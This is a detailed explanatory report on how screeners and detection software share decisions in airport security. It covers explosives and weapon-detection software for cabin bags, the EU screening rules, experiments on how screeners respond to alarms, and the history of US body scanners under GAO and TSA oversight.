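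*Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) reports a small experiment with subway baggage that fits this pattern. Eighteen graduate students worked with software that labelled each image dangerous or safe. When 70% of the software's labels were correct, the students and the software together had a detection sensitivity (d′) about 70% higher than the software alone. When 90% were correct, it was about 11% higher. Only six students worked at each level of reliability, and 30% of the images contained a forbidden item, so the exact percentages mean little for airports.

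Huegli and colleagues recommended sending every bag that triggers an alarm to secondary search, but CASRA's 2021 advice was conditional. If fewer than half of the alarms are correct, screeners should have clear instructions to send all of these bags to search, or the system should do so automatically. Nearly every airport meets that condition. Even with threat image projection and covert tests, only about 1–2% of images contain real or simulated explosives. At 2%, software with an 80% hit rate and a 5% false alarm rate would be right in only about one alarm in four.

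Automatically diverting alarmed bags is a stronger control than instructing screeners to search them. A screener facing a long queue can disregard an instruction, and a supervisor may tolerate it, but the screener cannot do this when a conveyor diverts every alarmed bag. An airport that relies on instructions should record how often screeners release alarmed bags without a search.

Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, found that screeners missed more knives when an explosives alarm marked the wrong place in the image. They considered this another reason to avoid having screeners resolve alarms on screen.

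The best argument for keeping on-screen resolution is that images are getting better. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2026) compared the decisions of 51 professional checked-baggage screeners on alarmed bags in two-dimensional and three-dimensional images of equal quality, and found strong evidence that three-dimensional images improve the combined performance of people and machine. Earlier work had suggested that poor image quality could reduce this benefit. Screeners may therefore dismiss fewer true alarms at a CT checkpoint than in the multi-view simulations. The improvement would have to be large, though, because screeners in the 2022 experiment sent only about half of the true alarms to search, and the break-even point is closer to nine in ten.

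All the airport experiments above are linked to one research group. Adrian Schwaninger, CASRA's chairman, co-wrote the published papers, and CASRA develops the simulators the group often uses. The screeners were professionals working with realistic images, but they knew they were in a test, and far more of the bags held bombs than at any airport. A replication by an independent group using current CT machines would be valuable. Until then, an airport that wants screeners to dismiss explosives alarms should have to show that its own staff can do so safely.

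### The European rules

EU law has allowed software to clear images for years, but it increasingly limits when screeners can dismiss explosives alarms. The Commission's original 2015 regulation required either a screener to view each X-ray or EDS image or "auto clear software" to analyse it. Screeners had to resolve all alarms to their own satisfaction. This wording did not require a search, so a screener could settle an explosives alarm from the image. Airports were often stricter, and CASRA reported in 2021 that those in most countries sent every cabin bag with an explosives alarm to secondary search.

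From April 2023, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566* (2023) rewrote both rules. It narrowed the use of software for clearing images and made the treatment of an alarm depend on its cause.

| Equipment for cabin bags | Who examines the image | Explosives alarm | APID alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain X-ray | Screener views every image | None | None |
| EDS without APID software, installed before 1 July 2023 | Screener views every image | Screener must be satisfied; a second screening method is compulsory if an article's identity is unclear | None |
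| EDS without APID software, installed later | Screener views every image | Second screening method | None |
| EDS with APID software | Screener or APID software | Second screening method | Screener must be satisfied |

How the decision is divided depends first on the scanner. If it is a plain X-ray machine, a screener must look at every image. The 2015 text would have let auto clear software do this instead, but the 2023 text does not. APID software, which detects guns and knives, counts as a screening method only in combination with EDS equipment, so an airport cannot add it to a plain X-ray machine and stop having screeners look at the images.

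If APID software analyses the images from an EDS, screeners do not have to view those on which neither it nor the explosives software has alarmed. Without APID software, a screener must view every image, because the explosives software does not check for guns or knives.

An EDS must alarm when it detects explosive or chemical material, or when an item prevents it from checking for such material. Staff must normally resolve either kind of alarm by screening the bag again with an additional method, so a screener cannot clear the bag just by looking longer at the same image. APID alarms do not require this, so a screener who sees on screen that a supposed knife is a comb can clear the bag.

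This split follows the difference between material and shape and agrees with the experiments on explosives, but much less evidence supports it for APID alarms. In June 2025, CASRA's *Experiment on how APIDS affect image analysis* announced an eye-tracking study of screeners working with software that highlights guns and knives, but the analysis was still under way. Screeners probably judge shapes better than substances, but that does not show how many true APID alarms they would dismiss during a busy shift.

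The exception for older equipment applies only to EDS machines that airports installed before July 2023 and use without APID software. An airport that adds APID software to one of these machines may leave images unviewed, but it can no longer resolve explosives alarms on screen.

Whether the exchange saves staff depends on the explosives software. At the invented checkpoint, full viewing with on-screen resolution took 5.1 screener-hours per 1,000 bags. In this example, the airport adds APID software, which alarms on another 5% of harmless bags, and screeners send a fifth of those alarms to search. All the explosives alarms now lead to a search as well.

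| False alarm rate of the explosives software | Hours before adding APID software | Hours after | Bags searched before | Bags searched after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.1 | 5.9 | 47 | 110 |
| 5% | 4.7 | 3.3 | 39 | 60 |

If the explosives software has a false alarm rate of 10%, screeners no longer look at 850 of every 1,000 images, but the airport still needs more staff time than before. At a rate of 5%, it saves almost a third of that time. The purchase would look worthwhile in both cases if the business case counted only viewing time. The airport should ask for the software's false alarm rate on its own passengers' bags, since rates in operation can be higher than in certification tests.

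The regulation also requires, with some exceptions, that EDS equipment and APID software have an "EU Stamp" marking or "EU Stamp pending" status before airports install them. There are three standards for APID software, and a separate Commission decision contains the detailed requirements. When an airport combines the software with certain classes of EDS, its staff must still follow the concept of operations for that class when they screen liquids and large electronic items, so buying the software does not by itself let passengers leave these items in their bags. The rules on viewing images and resolving alarms also apply to items carried by staff and other non-passengers.

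The European Commission's amendment of February 2026 changed rules on matters such as access to restricted areas and airport supplies, but did not change the chapter on passengers and cabin baggage. The Commission amends the regulation often, so a buyer should check the latest consolidated text before signing a contract. National authorities may also apply stricter measures, and an airport's own authority could still require screeners to view every image.

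### Software that clears bags unseen

Alarm-only viewing for cabin bags went from a prospect to a certified product in about four years. In a 2022 issue listed on its *News & Newsletter* page, CASRA wrote that combining explosives and APID software could in future allow at least a share of cabin bags to be screened automatically, with no human inspection. On 21 April 2026, the scanner manufacturer Smiths Detection (2026) announced that the European Civil Aviation Conference, a body of European aviation authorities, had certified its APID software. The certificate covers the software when used with one of the company's CT scanners and confirms that it meets Standard 1, one of the three EU standards.

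The company said that the certification clears the way for alarm-only screening at checkpoints. The certificate shows that the product met a required level of performance, but an airport cannot tell from it what share of threats the software will find among its own passengers' bags or how many harmless bags it will flag. A certified product still requires national approval, new procedures and staff training before an airport can use it in a working lane.

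Canada is at an earlier stage. The Canadian Air Transport Security Authority (CATSA), which screens passengers there, began collecting data in December 2025 with APID software on a multi-view X-ray machine at Toronto Pearson International Airport. According to its *Beyond the Checkpoint*, CATSA is reviewing the data for detection performance and false alarms, and an internal working group is guiding further evaluation and airport trials. Recording live traffic before letting the software clear anything makes sense because it shows the false alarm rate on ordinary luggage at no risk to passengers. An airport still needs deliberate tests to measure the hit rate, since hardly any of those bags will contain a threat.

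Descriptions of such systems often stress that a person stays in charge, which can mean two very different things. If people decide on every bag, a screener looks at each image and can stop a bag that the software did not flag. If people decide only on alarms, a screener can only confirm or dismiss them. In the invented checkpoint with both kinds of software, screeners would see 150 of every 1,000 harmless bags, and the other 850 would pass without any human decision. To judge a claim that "the screener makes the final decision", a reader needs to know how many bags the screener sees.

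Responsibility for mistakes changes as well. With alarm-only viewing and on-screen resolution, the system in the example misses 28 of every 100 threats. Screeners dismiss the alarm on 8 of these, and nobody looks at the other 20 because the software raises no alarm. More screener training could reduce the 8 but not the 20, which depend on the software, its threshold and whoever approved them. A review that starts with the screener's performance would therefore start with the wrong cause for most of the misses.

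Researchers use the term "automated decision" for two different procedures. Zhou also tested a mode with this name, in which the software hid the images it judged safe and students rechecked only those it judged dangerous. In airport studies, the term means that every bag that triggers an alarm is searched, and screeners cannot dismiss the alarm. Results for one procedure are therefore not evidence for the other.

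The students in Zhou's study rated their faith in the hidden-image mode lowest among three alarm designs when the software was right 70% or 80% of the time, and highest when it was right 90% of the time. These differences were not statistically significant, and Zhou did not compare detection in this mode with the other two. The ratings are at best a hint about how screeners might feel, and they don't show that hiding images is safe at 90% accuracy, since a system that accurate can still miss one threat in ten.

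Full viewing also has a benefit that the hit rates don't measure. When a screener finds a weapon in a bag that the software passed, the airport learns that the software has failed. With alarm-only viewing, screeners don't see those bags, so the software could become worse at detecting some item without anyone noticing until a test exposed it. Testing therefore has to find many of the failures that screeners would have found under full viewing.

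As a compromise, the airport could show screeners a random share of the images without alarms. In the example, viewing 10% of them would raise detection by only one percentage point and take about 0.4 screener-hours per 1,000 bags. But the airport would keep a continuous, independent check on the software and could quickly raise the share if screeners found threats the software had missed. Screeners would also keep some practice with ordinary images, which they will need whenever the software breaks down.

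Changing how software and screeners divide the decision also changes the jobs of the staff involved. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets worldwide aviation standards, warns in its *Toolkit on Human Factors and Technology* that technology can influence decisions for better or worse, especially when it makes part of the decision itself, as an EDS does when it draws frames. ICAO recommends training screeners, supervisors and managers in new decision procedures as well as in the equipment, and suggests testing the procedures in a trial. The trial should include the staff who search bags, since having them search bags for alarms that screeners could otherwise dismiss can more than double their work, even if the scanner stays the same.

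## How screeners respond to alarms and to silence

The case for searching every bag with an explosives alarm rests on how screeners respond to alarms when they can choose whether to search. They may dismiss true alarms because they have seen so many false ones, pass a threat because the software raised no alarm, or miss a threat because an alarm marked something else in the bag. The same screeners will, within an hour, dismiss alarms as if they distrust the software and pass threats it didn't flag as if they trust it.

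### Dismissing true alarms

Psychologists call it the cry-wolf effect when people stop acting on alarms after many false ones. Screeners could learn this habit because they see so many false alarms. In a hypothetical example, a screener views an image every 10 seconds in six 20-minute spells a day, and the software has a false alarm rate of 7%. The screener sees about 50 false alarms a day, or about 10,000 in a year of 200 working days, and may never see an alarm for a real bomb in their career.

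Expecting the next alarm to be false is therefore correct. The mistake is to conclude that the bag can go. A search is worthwhile whenever

chance of a threat > cost of a search / (cost of a search + cost of a missed threat).

If an authority considers a missed bomb a million times as bad as a needless search, a search is justified when the chance that a bag contains a bomb is above about one in a million. The hypothetical detector described earlier has a 75% hit rate and a 7% false alarm rate, and one bag in a million contains a bomb. About one in 93,000 of its alarms is correct, so every alarm justifies a search. A bag that raises no alarm has about a one in 3.7 million chance of containing a bomb, which is too low to justify one. A screener with 15 seconds per image can't work this out, and how much worse a missed bomb is than a needless search is a policy decision.

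The best evidence on the cry-wolf effect in screeners comes from *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* (Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2020), the simulation described earlier with three versions of explosives software. Hügli's name is spelled Huegli in the later papers. The 122 screeners looked for guns, knives, complete bombs and more difficult explosive targets. The table shows the rates CASRA published and two measures calculated from them, d′ and the share of images on which the software was right. The rates imply that about 9% of the images held explosives.

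| Software | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | Images judged correctly | Alarms that were correct | Alarms screeners acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High detection | 86% | 20% | 1.9 | 81% | 30% | 28% |
| Few false alarms | 60% | 5% | 1.9 | 92% | 50% | 48% |
| Active on a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 0.8 | 88% | 30% | 32% |

Compliance followed the predictive value almost exactly, rather than accuracy or d′, which was the same for the first two versions. Accuracy is a particularly poor guide for a buyer, because the version that found 21% of explosives was right more often than the one that found 86%. Hügli and colleagues concluded that d′ and predictive value together describe such software better than accuracy alone.

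Screeners accepted 28% of the alarms from the high-detection software but kept about half of the true ones, even on the difficult targets, so they were not dismissing alarms at random. With complete bombs, which trained screeners can often recognise unaided, the combined hit rate stayed between 79% and 88% whichever version of the software they used. The cry-wolf effect reduces detection when screeners have seen many false alarms and can't tell much from the image themselves.

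Screeners also helped by dismissing most of the high-detection software's false alarms. The false alarm rate for screeners and software combined was similar across all three versions, although one version alarmed on four times as many harmless bags as the others.

In the 2022 experiment by Huegli and colleagues, screeners dismissed about half of the true alarms and about nine in ten of the false ones. A dismissal therefore cut the odds of a bomb roughly in half, but the alarm had already raised those odds more than eightfold. A bag whose alarm a screener had dismissed was still four to five times as likely to hold a bomb as a bag that nobody had screened, and about 20 times as likely as a bag that both the software and the screener had passed. These ratios don't depend on how common bombs are, but they assume that screeners behave at the airport as they did in the test.

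### Passing threats that raised no alarm

An omission error is a miss caused by treating the absence of an alarm as clearance. In the 2022 experiment, the software alarmed on 12 of the 16 bombs and on 34 harmless images. Only four of the 338 images without an alarm held a bomb. A screener who assumed that none did would have been right 99% of the time, so Huegli and colleagues described high reliance as seemingly rational. But screeners passed most of the unalarmed bombs, especially on harder images.

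The researchers blame over-reliance on the software for the missed bombs. Their figures alone can't establish this, because a screener who fails to recognise a bomb also passes the bag. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed to show the same unmarked bombs to screeners working without software, but that group saw only the easier images.

Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019), in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, tested 30 certified screeners and 31 students, and gave half of each group software that marked guns and knives. The software never missed a threat, so every image without an alarm was harmless. Screeners with the software passed 96% of these images and students 88%, which the researchers reported as a difference in reliance. But judging by the scores of participants without the software, screeners would have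 passed about 94% of harmless images anyway, and students about 89%. So the gap between the groups probably reflects skill at recognising harmless bags, and the software probably contributed little.

In the 2022 figures, screeners stopped fewer bags of every kind when the images were harder, whether or not there was an alarm and whether or not the bag was dangerous. d′, a measure of how well they told bombs from harmless contents, hardly changed. Calculated from the group averages, it is about 1.3 on both easier and harder images for bags with alarms, and it falls from 1.1 to 1.0 for bags without. By this measure, the main change was that screeners needed stronger evidence to stop a bag. But d′ calculated this way assumes that the evidence varies equally for harmless and dangerous bags, which it does not, so some of the change may be a loss of ability, mainly on bags without alarms.

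Low compliance and high reliance can therefore both come from a habit of passing bags when the image is unclear. Training screeners to trust the software more might lead them to dismiss fewer true alarms, but it would also encourage them to pass threats that the software missed. Training them to trust it less risks making them dismiss more true alarms. A fixed rule for alarms, plus a separate duty to inspect images without alarms, avoids this trade-off.

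### Alarms that mark the wrong place

A miscue is an alarm that marks the wrong place in an image while a real threat lies elsewhere in it. A red frame attracts the eye, so the screener examines the marked item first. After deciding it is harmless, the screener may end the search too soon or search the rest of the image less carefully.

Huegli and colleagues tested this in 2025 with 112 screeners. They analysed results from 99 of them, after excluding incomplete sessions and seven people with unusually low detection rates. The images contained 64 bombs, 32 guns and 32 knives. The explosives software marked 48 of the bombs and raised 32 false alarms for every group, and only the position of the false alarms differed between groups.

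| Group | False alarms on harmless bags | Miscues on bags with guns | Miscues on bags with knives | Bombs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms only | 32 | 0 | 0 | 93% |
| Miscues only | 0 | 16 | 16 | 92% |
| Both | 16 | 8 | 8 | 90% |

The two groups of screeners with miscues detected knives at a rate about 8 percentage points lower than the group without miscues. The drop was smaller for guns, which are larger and vary less in shape.

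The 8-point loss is an average over all the knives, but miscues affected only half of them in the miscues-only group and a quarter in the mixed group. If the whole loss fell on the affected images, a miscue lowered the chance of finding a knife by about 16 points in the first group and 32 points in the second. To explain the difference, the researchers plausibly suggest that screeners who saw only miscues could learn that a wrong alarm always meant another threat in the bag, whereas those in the mixed group could not. Airports resemble the mixed group but have a far higher share of ordinary false alarms.

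Miscues should be much less common at an airport than in the experiment. If false alarms are as common on bags with knives as on other bags, software with a 7% false alarm rate will produce a miscue on 7% of the bags with knives. A loss of 16 to 32 points on the miscued bags would lower overall knife detection by only one or two points. With a 20% false alarm rate, it would fall by three to six points. These estimates may be too low, because Huegli and colleagues expect stronger effects in real work, where threats are rarer. They also cite an experiment with greyscale images in which students missed most of the threats when a miscue was present, and suggest that colour may have protected their own screeners.

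The 2025 results for bombs look very different from those of 2022. The software had a 75% hit rate in both experiments, but in 2025 the screeners and the software together found at least 90%. To reach that figure, screeners must have acted on at least 87% of the true alarms and found at least 60% of the bombs the software missed. The bombs in 2025 were of a kind that trained screeners recognise well. An airport could make on-screen resolution look safe by testing it with easy targets, so an authority approving it should require difficult ones.

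Screeners also acted on correct alarms far more often than on wrong ones, and were especially good at rejecting wrong alarms when all of these were miscues. Huegli and colleagues therefore reject complacency as an explanation, since complacent screeners would accept alarms without checking them. They add that complacency could hardly develop when only 48 of the 80 alarms were correct.

They still recommend searching every bag with an explosives alarm. A screener who correctly judges the red frame to be a false alarm may still pass a bag that contains a knife, and a search gives someone else a chance to find it. The search has to cover the whole bag, because a trace test can resolve the explosives alarm without revealing a knife.

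CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 34* (2025) gives milder advice based on the same experiment. It recommends telling screeners to inspect the entire image after every explosives alarm, and buying CT equipment, which raises fewer false alarms. The instruction is easy to give but may not achieve much. Screeners in the experiment still missed more knives even though they knew that miscues could occur and had practised on 66 images with feedback. However, nobody had explicitly told them to finish searching the image, so a firm instruction could help somewhat.

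It is also unclear whether screeners fail to look at the knife or look at it without recognising it. Response times were similar in all three groups, so there is no direct sign that miscues led screeners to end the search early, though time spent on the marked item could hide such an effect. CASRA's eye-tracking study may help settle this, because it measures how long screeners fixate on threats with and without APID software. Airports are already installing this software. In January 2026, Bielby reported in *Frankfurt Airport deploys APIDS software at checkpoints* that the operator Fraport was introducing it to help staff evaluate images. Screeners who see frames from two kinds of software will have more to look at and more wrong frames to reject.

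### How far people fall short of ideal use

A screener using software should at least do better than the software alone, because a person and a machine that make different mistakes should be able to correct each other. Statistical models show how much better they could do. If an aid reports only "threat" or "no threat", an ideal user would lower their threshold for stopping a bag when the aid gives an alarm and raise it when it doesn't, by an amount that depends on how reliable the aid is.

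The table uses an invented person who is right 80% of the time alone and an aid that is right 93% of the time. Half of the images contain a threat. The person and the aid each make misses and false alarms equally often, and their errors are independent.

| How the person uses the aid | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | 80% |
| Follows it half the time, at random | 86.5% |
| Always follows it | 93% |
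| Adjusts the threshold ideally | 94% |
| Ideally combines both sets of evidence, including how strong the aid's evidence is | 96% |

Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley (2021), in *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task*, compared people's performance with models of how a person might use an automated aid. Participants looked for knives in coloured X-ray images, with and without an aid that was right 93% of the time and displayed its verdict in words. Their performance came closest to the least efficient model the researchers considered, in which a person defers to the aid with a probability of 50%. Results were similar across three experiments that varied when the verdict appeared, how certain the target was and how common threats were.

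People can perform at that level without literally tossing a coin, for example by following the aid on some images and overruling it on others for reasons that turn out to be poor. In the invented example, they score 6.5 percentage points lower than if they had always followed the aid, and a perfect user would score only one point higher than that. When an aid is much more accurate than the person and gives only two verdicts, using discretion can improve results only slightly and can make them much worse.

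The last row of the table suggests software should also report how sure it is. Zhou tried this in the subway study with a graded alarm that used four messages. The next table shows the settings for software that was right 90% of the time, with 30 threats in 100 images. The final column applies the same settings to a checkpoint with one threat per million bags.

| Message | Images with a threat | Harmless images | Share with a threat | Share at one in a million |
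|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | 24 | 3 | 89% | 1 in 54,000 |
| Warning | 3 | 4 | 43% | 1 in 570,000 |
| Possible safe | 2 | 7 | 22% | 1 in 1.5 million |
| Safe | 1 | 56 | 2% | 1 in 24 million |

At this level of reliability, the students did significantly worse with the graded alarm than with the two-message alarm. An ideal user would have done at least as well with it, because graded messages carry more information than a plain "danger" or "safe". The students' d′ with the graded alarm was 1.87, compared with 2.56 for the software alone and, by Zhou's estimate, roughly 2 for most students working unaided. Zhou suggests that the extra messages caused stress and confusion when following the software would have been enough.

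Zhou recommends graded alarms for less reliable software, but the difference between the formats was not significant when the software was right 70% or 80% of the time. The study is too small to show which format an airport should use, but it is a reason not to assume that more detail will help. Airports would also need to choose the wording carefully, because at a real checkpoint even a "danger" alarm would nearly always be wrong.

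### Experience and stated trust

In the 2019 experiment, participants with software could choose between no support, a frame around the whole bag and a frame around the suspicious item. The software raised the students' d′ from 1.15 to 1.49. The screeners' d′ barely differed, at 2.29 without the software and 2.33 with it. Three of the 15 screeners who had the software kept it off throughout.

Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest that novices base their decisions on the aid and experts use it to confirm their own. That fits the earlier finding that explosives software helps new screeners most, but the researchers did not ask participants how they used the aid. The task also favoured the experts, because it involved only guns and knives. Experienced screeners could gain more from software that marks substances they cannot identify by eye. The experiment therefore gives little support for letting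 them turn such software off, and an airport that allowed this would no longer know the combined hit rate of its lanes.

Questionnaires about trust predict little of this behaviour. In the 2022 experiment, Huegli and colleagues found no significant correlation between screeners' stated trust and their compliance (−0.11) or reliance (0.14). In 2025, average trust was about 3 on a seven-point scale in all three groups, although the groups differed in how often they acted on wrong alarms. The 2019 study found a clear link only among students, whose trust correlated with compliance at 0.56 in a group of 15. A manager can learn more about how well screeners use the software by recording what they do with alarms than by asking whether they trust it.

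### What experiments with many threats cannot show

All these experiments had to include enough threats to produce usable statistics in a session of about an hour, so alarms were correct far more often than they are in real airport screening. The last two rows of the table again use the invented detector.

| Setting | Images with a target the software looks for | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
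| Hügli and colleagues, 2020 | About 9% | 30–50% |
| Huegli and colleagues, 2022 | 4% | 26% |
| Huegli and colleagues, 2025 | 12% | 60% |
| Zhou, two-message alarm | 30% | 50–79% |
| Airport, counting test items | 1–2% | 10–18% |
| Airport, real bombs only | One in a million | 1 in 93,000 |

Compliance followed the predictive value in 2020, so screeners at work probably dismiss a larger share of true alarms than they did in the laboratory, though we can't tell from these data how much larger. Extending the 2020 pattern linearly would put compliance close to zero, but screeners distinguish true alarms from false ones better than that pattern suggests. People also miss a larger share of threats in unaided searches when threats are rare, which would add to omission errors.

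Other differences could work in the opposite direction. A screener in a live lane knows that dismissing an alarm could bring down an aircraft, and may be more careful than someone viewing images in a training room. But the screener also has a queue waiting, and a one-hour session can't reproduce the effect of 10,000 false alarms a year.

Screeners also get different feedback at checkpoints than in the experiments. In the 2022 and 2025 experiments, they learned how reliable the software was from practice images that included its misses. At a checkpoint, a search reveals each false alarm within minutes, but a bag that wrongly passes leaves with its owner. Screeners therefore learn about the software's false alarms from daily work, but learn almost nothing about its misses unless tests reveal them.

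The comparisons are more likely than the rates to hold at other airports. It is reasonable to expect lower compliance at an airport whose software raises more false alarms, and more omission errors on harder images. Screeners at one airport dismissed half of the true alarms in 2022, but it would be unwise to promise a regulator that screeners elsewhere will dismiss only half.

### Alarm format, instructions and error rates

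For explosives, the evidence favours using a single kind of alarm that always sends the bag to secondary search. Graded messages would encourage screeners to judge which alarms matter, which they do worst with the most difficult targets. If an airport wants to use the software's confidence level, it can set the alarm threshold centrally or give the level to the staff who search the bag.

The timing of the frame is worth testing. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* reports, from earlier work on medical images, that over-reliance on computer marks is especially strong when the marks appear with the image and weaker when they appear after the reader has made an initial decision. It recommends caution in how designers present such marks. A checkpoint could display the explosives alarm only after the screener has judged the image for guns and knives. If 7% of images needed a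 second look of five seconds, the extra viewing time would be about six minutes per 1,000 bags. Boskemper and colleagues found that timing made little difference, but their aid gave a verdict in words and had no frame to draw the eye.

Instructions should cover three situations separately:

- After an explosives alarm, the bag goes to search whatever the screener thinks of the marked item.
- If the screener views an image without an alarm, it needs a full inspection for bombs as well as for guns and knives.
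- The person who opens an alarmed bag searches all of it, including the parts outside the frame.

Screeners should also know the software's error rates, but this knowledge alone will not correct their behaviour. Those in the 2022 experiment knew the exact rates and still dismissed about half of the true alarms. In an experiment with 120 students, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues found that explaining why the software fails made participants slower without improving detection (*Some cues are more equal than others*, 2020).

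In *Knowledge, mental models, and trust regarding AI for baggage screening*, Staufer, Schwaninger and Sterchi (2025) gave 33 screeners either basic or detailed information about APID software. Screeners given the detailed information knew more facts about the software, but they were no better at explaining its correct and incorrect suggestions in actual images, and did not trust it more. Staufer and colleagues propose discussing examples of the software's decisions and letting screeners practise with it. The examples should include miscues and threats that the software missed, because screeners rarely see either at work.

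Screeners can do more with plain statements such as "it misses one bomb in four" and "expect about eight false alarms in a 20-minute spell" than with an overall accuracy figure. The software in the 2020 experiment could truthfully have been described as "88% accurate", even though it found only 21% of explosives. The briefing should also explain why an alarm that is almost certainly false still requires a search. Otherwise, screeners who learn how few alarms are real could easily conclude that dismissing them is sensible.

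## Body scanners: from a person reading the image to software marking a spot to search

Only software reads the images from US body scanners, so screeners cannot dismiss an alarm by studying the image. In the scanners' early years, people in another room read the images. TSA switched to software mainly to protect privacy, but the change led to more false alarms, which affect some passengers far more than others.

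### How the scanner works

The scanner sends radio waves with a wavelength of a few millimetres over the passenger's body. The waves pass through most clothing but reflect off skin and solid objects, and a computer turns the reflections into a three-dimensional image. In the rule that authorises the machines, TSA (2016) argued that they fill a gap left by metal detectors, which cannot find non-metallic explosives.

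An alarm means only that part of the scan doesn't match the software's model of a body surface. The cause may be a weapon, a forgotten tissue, baggy clothing, sequins or a prosthesis.

TSA began installing body scanners in 2008 and sped up the rollout after the attempted bombing of December 25, 2009. By 2020 it had 962 scanners at 340 airports, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *TSA Needs to Improve Monitoring of the Deployed Advanced Imaging Technology System* (2020).

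### What each arrangement tells the screener

At first, reviewers in remote rooms examined images of passengers' bodies and told the screeners at the scanner whether someone needed further screening. GAO's *Advanced Imaging Technology* (2014) explains that the reviewers could not see the passengers themselves. Now software draws a box on a generic outline of a person, and the screener at the scanner resolves the alarm with the passenger present.

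| | Remote reviewer | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what reads the body image | A person in another room | Software |
| What the screener at the scanner has | The passenger and the reviewer's verdict | The passenger and a box on an outline |
| What the screener lacks | The body image | The body image |
| Images without an alarm | A person has looked at them | No person has looked at them |

Neither arrangement lets one person see both the image and the passenger. A reviewer could recognise a harmless object by its shape, but could not see the turban or leg brace that explained an unusual shape. A screener with the outline can see the turban but not the shape that caused the alarm, and can only find out what it was by searching the passenger.

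In the terms used for cabin bags, TSA moved from full viewing to a system in which every alarm leads to a search and no person checks the other images. Leaving aside anything a screener notices by eye,

threats found = H × s,

where H is the software's hit rate and s is the share of correctly marked items that the screener finds. TSA's detection requirement counts a success only if the scanner identifies the item's location, which makes sense when the location decides where the screener searches.

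### Why TSA changed, and what it cost

Travellers and campaigners objected to strangers viewing images of passengers' bodies. TSA began installing the software in July 2011, and Congress made it compulsory in 2012. By law, each outline must be "the same as the images produced for all other screened individuals". One manufacturer, whose scanners used low-level X-rays, could not produce the software by the extended deadline of June 2013. TSA ended the contract and removed all the company's scanners.

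Congress had allowed TSA to postpone the change if the software was not substantially as effective as the earlier system. The public cannot judge whether it was, because GAO's comparison of how well the two systems detected threats is secret. GAO did report that, in the government's laboratory tests, scanners with the software had a higher false alarm rate than scanners with human reviewers.

That higher rate reduces the saving in staff. The software removes the need for a reviewer, but under the procedure GAO described, each lane still needed three screeners: one to direct passengers, and a man and a woman to run the scanner and do pat-downs. Suppose each scanner used to need one reviewer and handles 150 passengers an hour, the rate TSA requires. If the software raises the false alarm rate by 10 percentage points, screeners must do 15 more pat-downs an hour. If each pat-down takes one minute,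 a figure invented for this example, the extra work takes up a quarter of the staff time saved. An increase of 40 points would take up all of it, as would an increase of 20 points if each pat-down took two minutes.

TSA acknowledged that false alarms could raise its annual staffing costs but had not studied this when GAO asked. In 2016 TSA put the annual cost of the scanners at about $117 million for personnel and $57 million for equipment.

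Several people with metal implants or artificial joints told TSA that they preferred body scanners to metal detectors, which always went off for them and led to a pat-down.

### GAO's case for judging scanner and screener together

In 2014, GAO mainly criticized TSA for judging the scanners by laboratory results, which measured only the machine. At a checkpoint, the scanner has to mark the item and the screener then has to find it. GAO wanted TSA to measure the result of both steps, under current procedures, before buying the next generation of scanners.

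An invented example shows how this could change a purchase:

| Scanner | Hit rate in the laboratory | Share of marked items that screeners find | Threats found |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 75% | 68% |
| B | 85% | 90% | 77% |

A buyer who saw only the laboratory results would choose A. Screeners might do worse with A if it raised many more false alarms, since people who have done dozens of pat-downs in a shift and found nothing may search less carefully. The experiments on this cry-wolf effect used bag images, so its size in pat-downs is unknown, which is another reason to test the two together.

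GAO also found that TSA neglected information it could already have used. Airports had to run weekly drills with inert bombs, but almost half of those with body scanners reported no drill results for the scanners between March 2011 and February 2013. About four-fifths of the drills on people used metal detectors instead. Headquarters tracked each airport's pass rate but not its number of drills, and TSA officials admitted that a local director could score well by running a few easy ones. TSA had not decided which office should enforce the weekly drill requirement.

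The scanners recorded how many passengers they scanned, how many set off an alarm and where on the body, but headquarters did not collect the figures. Even with these figures, a pat-down that found nothing could mean either that the alarm was false or that the screener missed the item. This uncertainty hardly affects estimates of the false alarm rate, because real threats are so rare, but it matters a great deal when judging screeners. Only tests with planted items can show how often screeners miss them.

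DHS agreed with all four of GAO's recommendations. GAO later recorded what TSA did about them:

| Recommendation | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Put one office in charge of the drills and analyse the results | TSA cancelled the drills in May 2014, saying that they used too many resources and produced no meaningful data |
| Collect airport data to learn what false alarms cost | In December 2016 TSA called this infeasible at working airports |
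| Judge the next scanners together with their screeners | TSA did this in operational tests |
| Base the development schedule on scientific evidence | TSA obtained a technology plan from a Johns Hopkins University laboratory |

So TSA accepted the most important argument, at least for tests before a purchase. Its refusal to collect data on false alarms is harder to defend. In 2014 its own officials had told GAO that collecting data selectively need not take too much work, and by 2022 TSA was recording alarm and pat-down rates at a sample of airports each year to plan its staffing.

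Once the scanners were in use, TSA still did not measure the two steps together. In 2020 the DHS Office of Inspector General found that TSA had not assessed the scanners' detection rate since installing them. Screeners placed a test object in the machine before each shift to confirm that it worked, but this did not measure how often it would detect a threat. Airports ran covert tests of how screeners resolved alarms, but these did not assess the scanner. TSA agreed to monitor both detection and the number of passengers scanned per hour. By May 2023 it had developed a kit for checking image quality, but that October GAO was still concerned that TSA had no specific plan for testing detection in scanners already at airports.

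### What may happen after an alarm

The European Commission's 2015 regulation allowed either a person or software to read the scanner image, while the US rule requires software. Under the European regulation, human reviewers had to work where they could not see the passenger, with no device that could record the image. The passenger's face had to be blurred, and passengers could ask for a reviewer of a particular gender.

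| | EU regulation as adopted in 2015 | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Body images | No storage; a reviewer's image must be deleted once the passenger is cleared; no link to identity | Software shows the same generic outline for everyone |
| After an alarm | The cause must be resolved | The screener usually pats down the marked area, and sometimes adds a trace test |
| Declining the scanner | A right, with at least a hand search instead | Generally allowed, with a pat-down instead |
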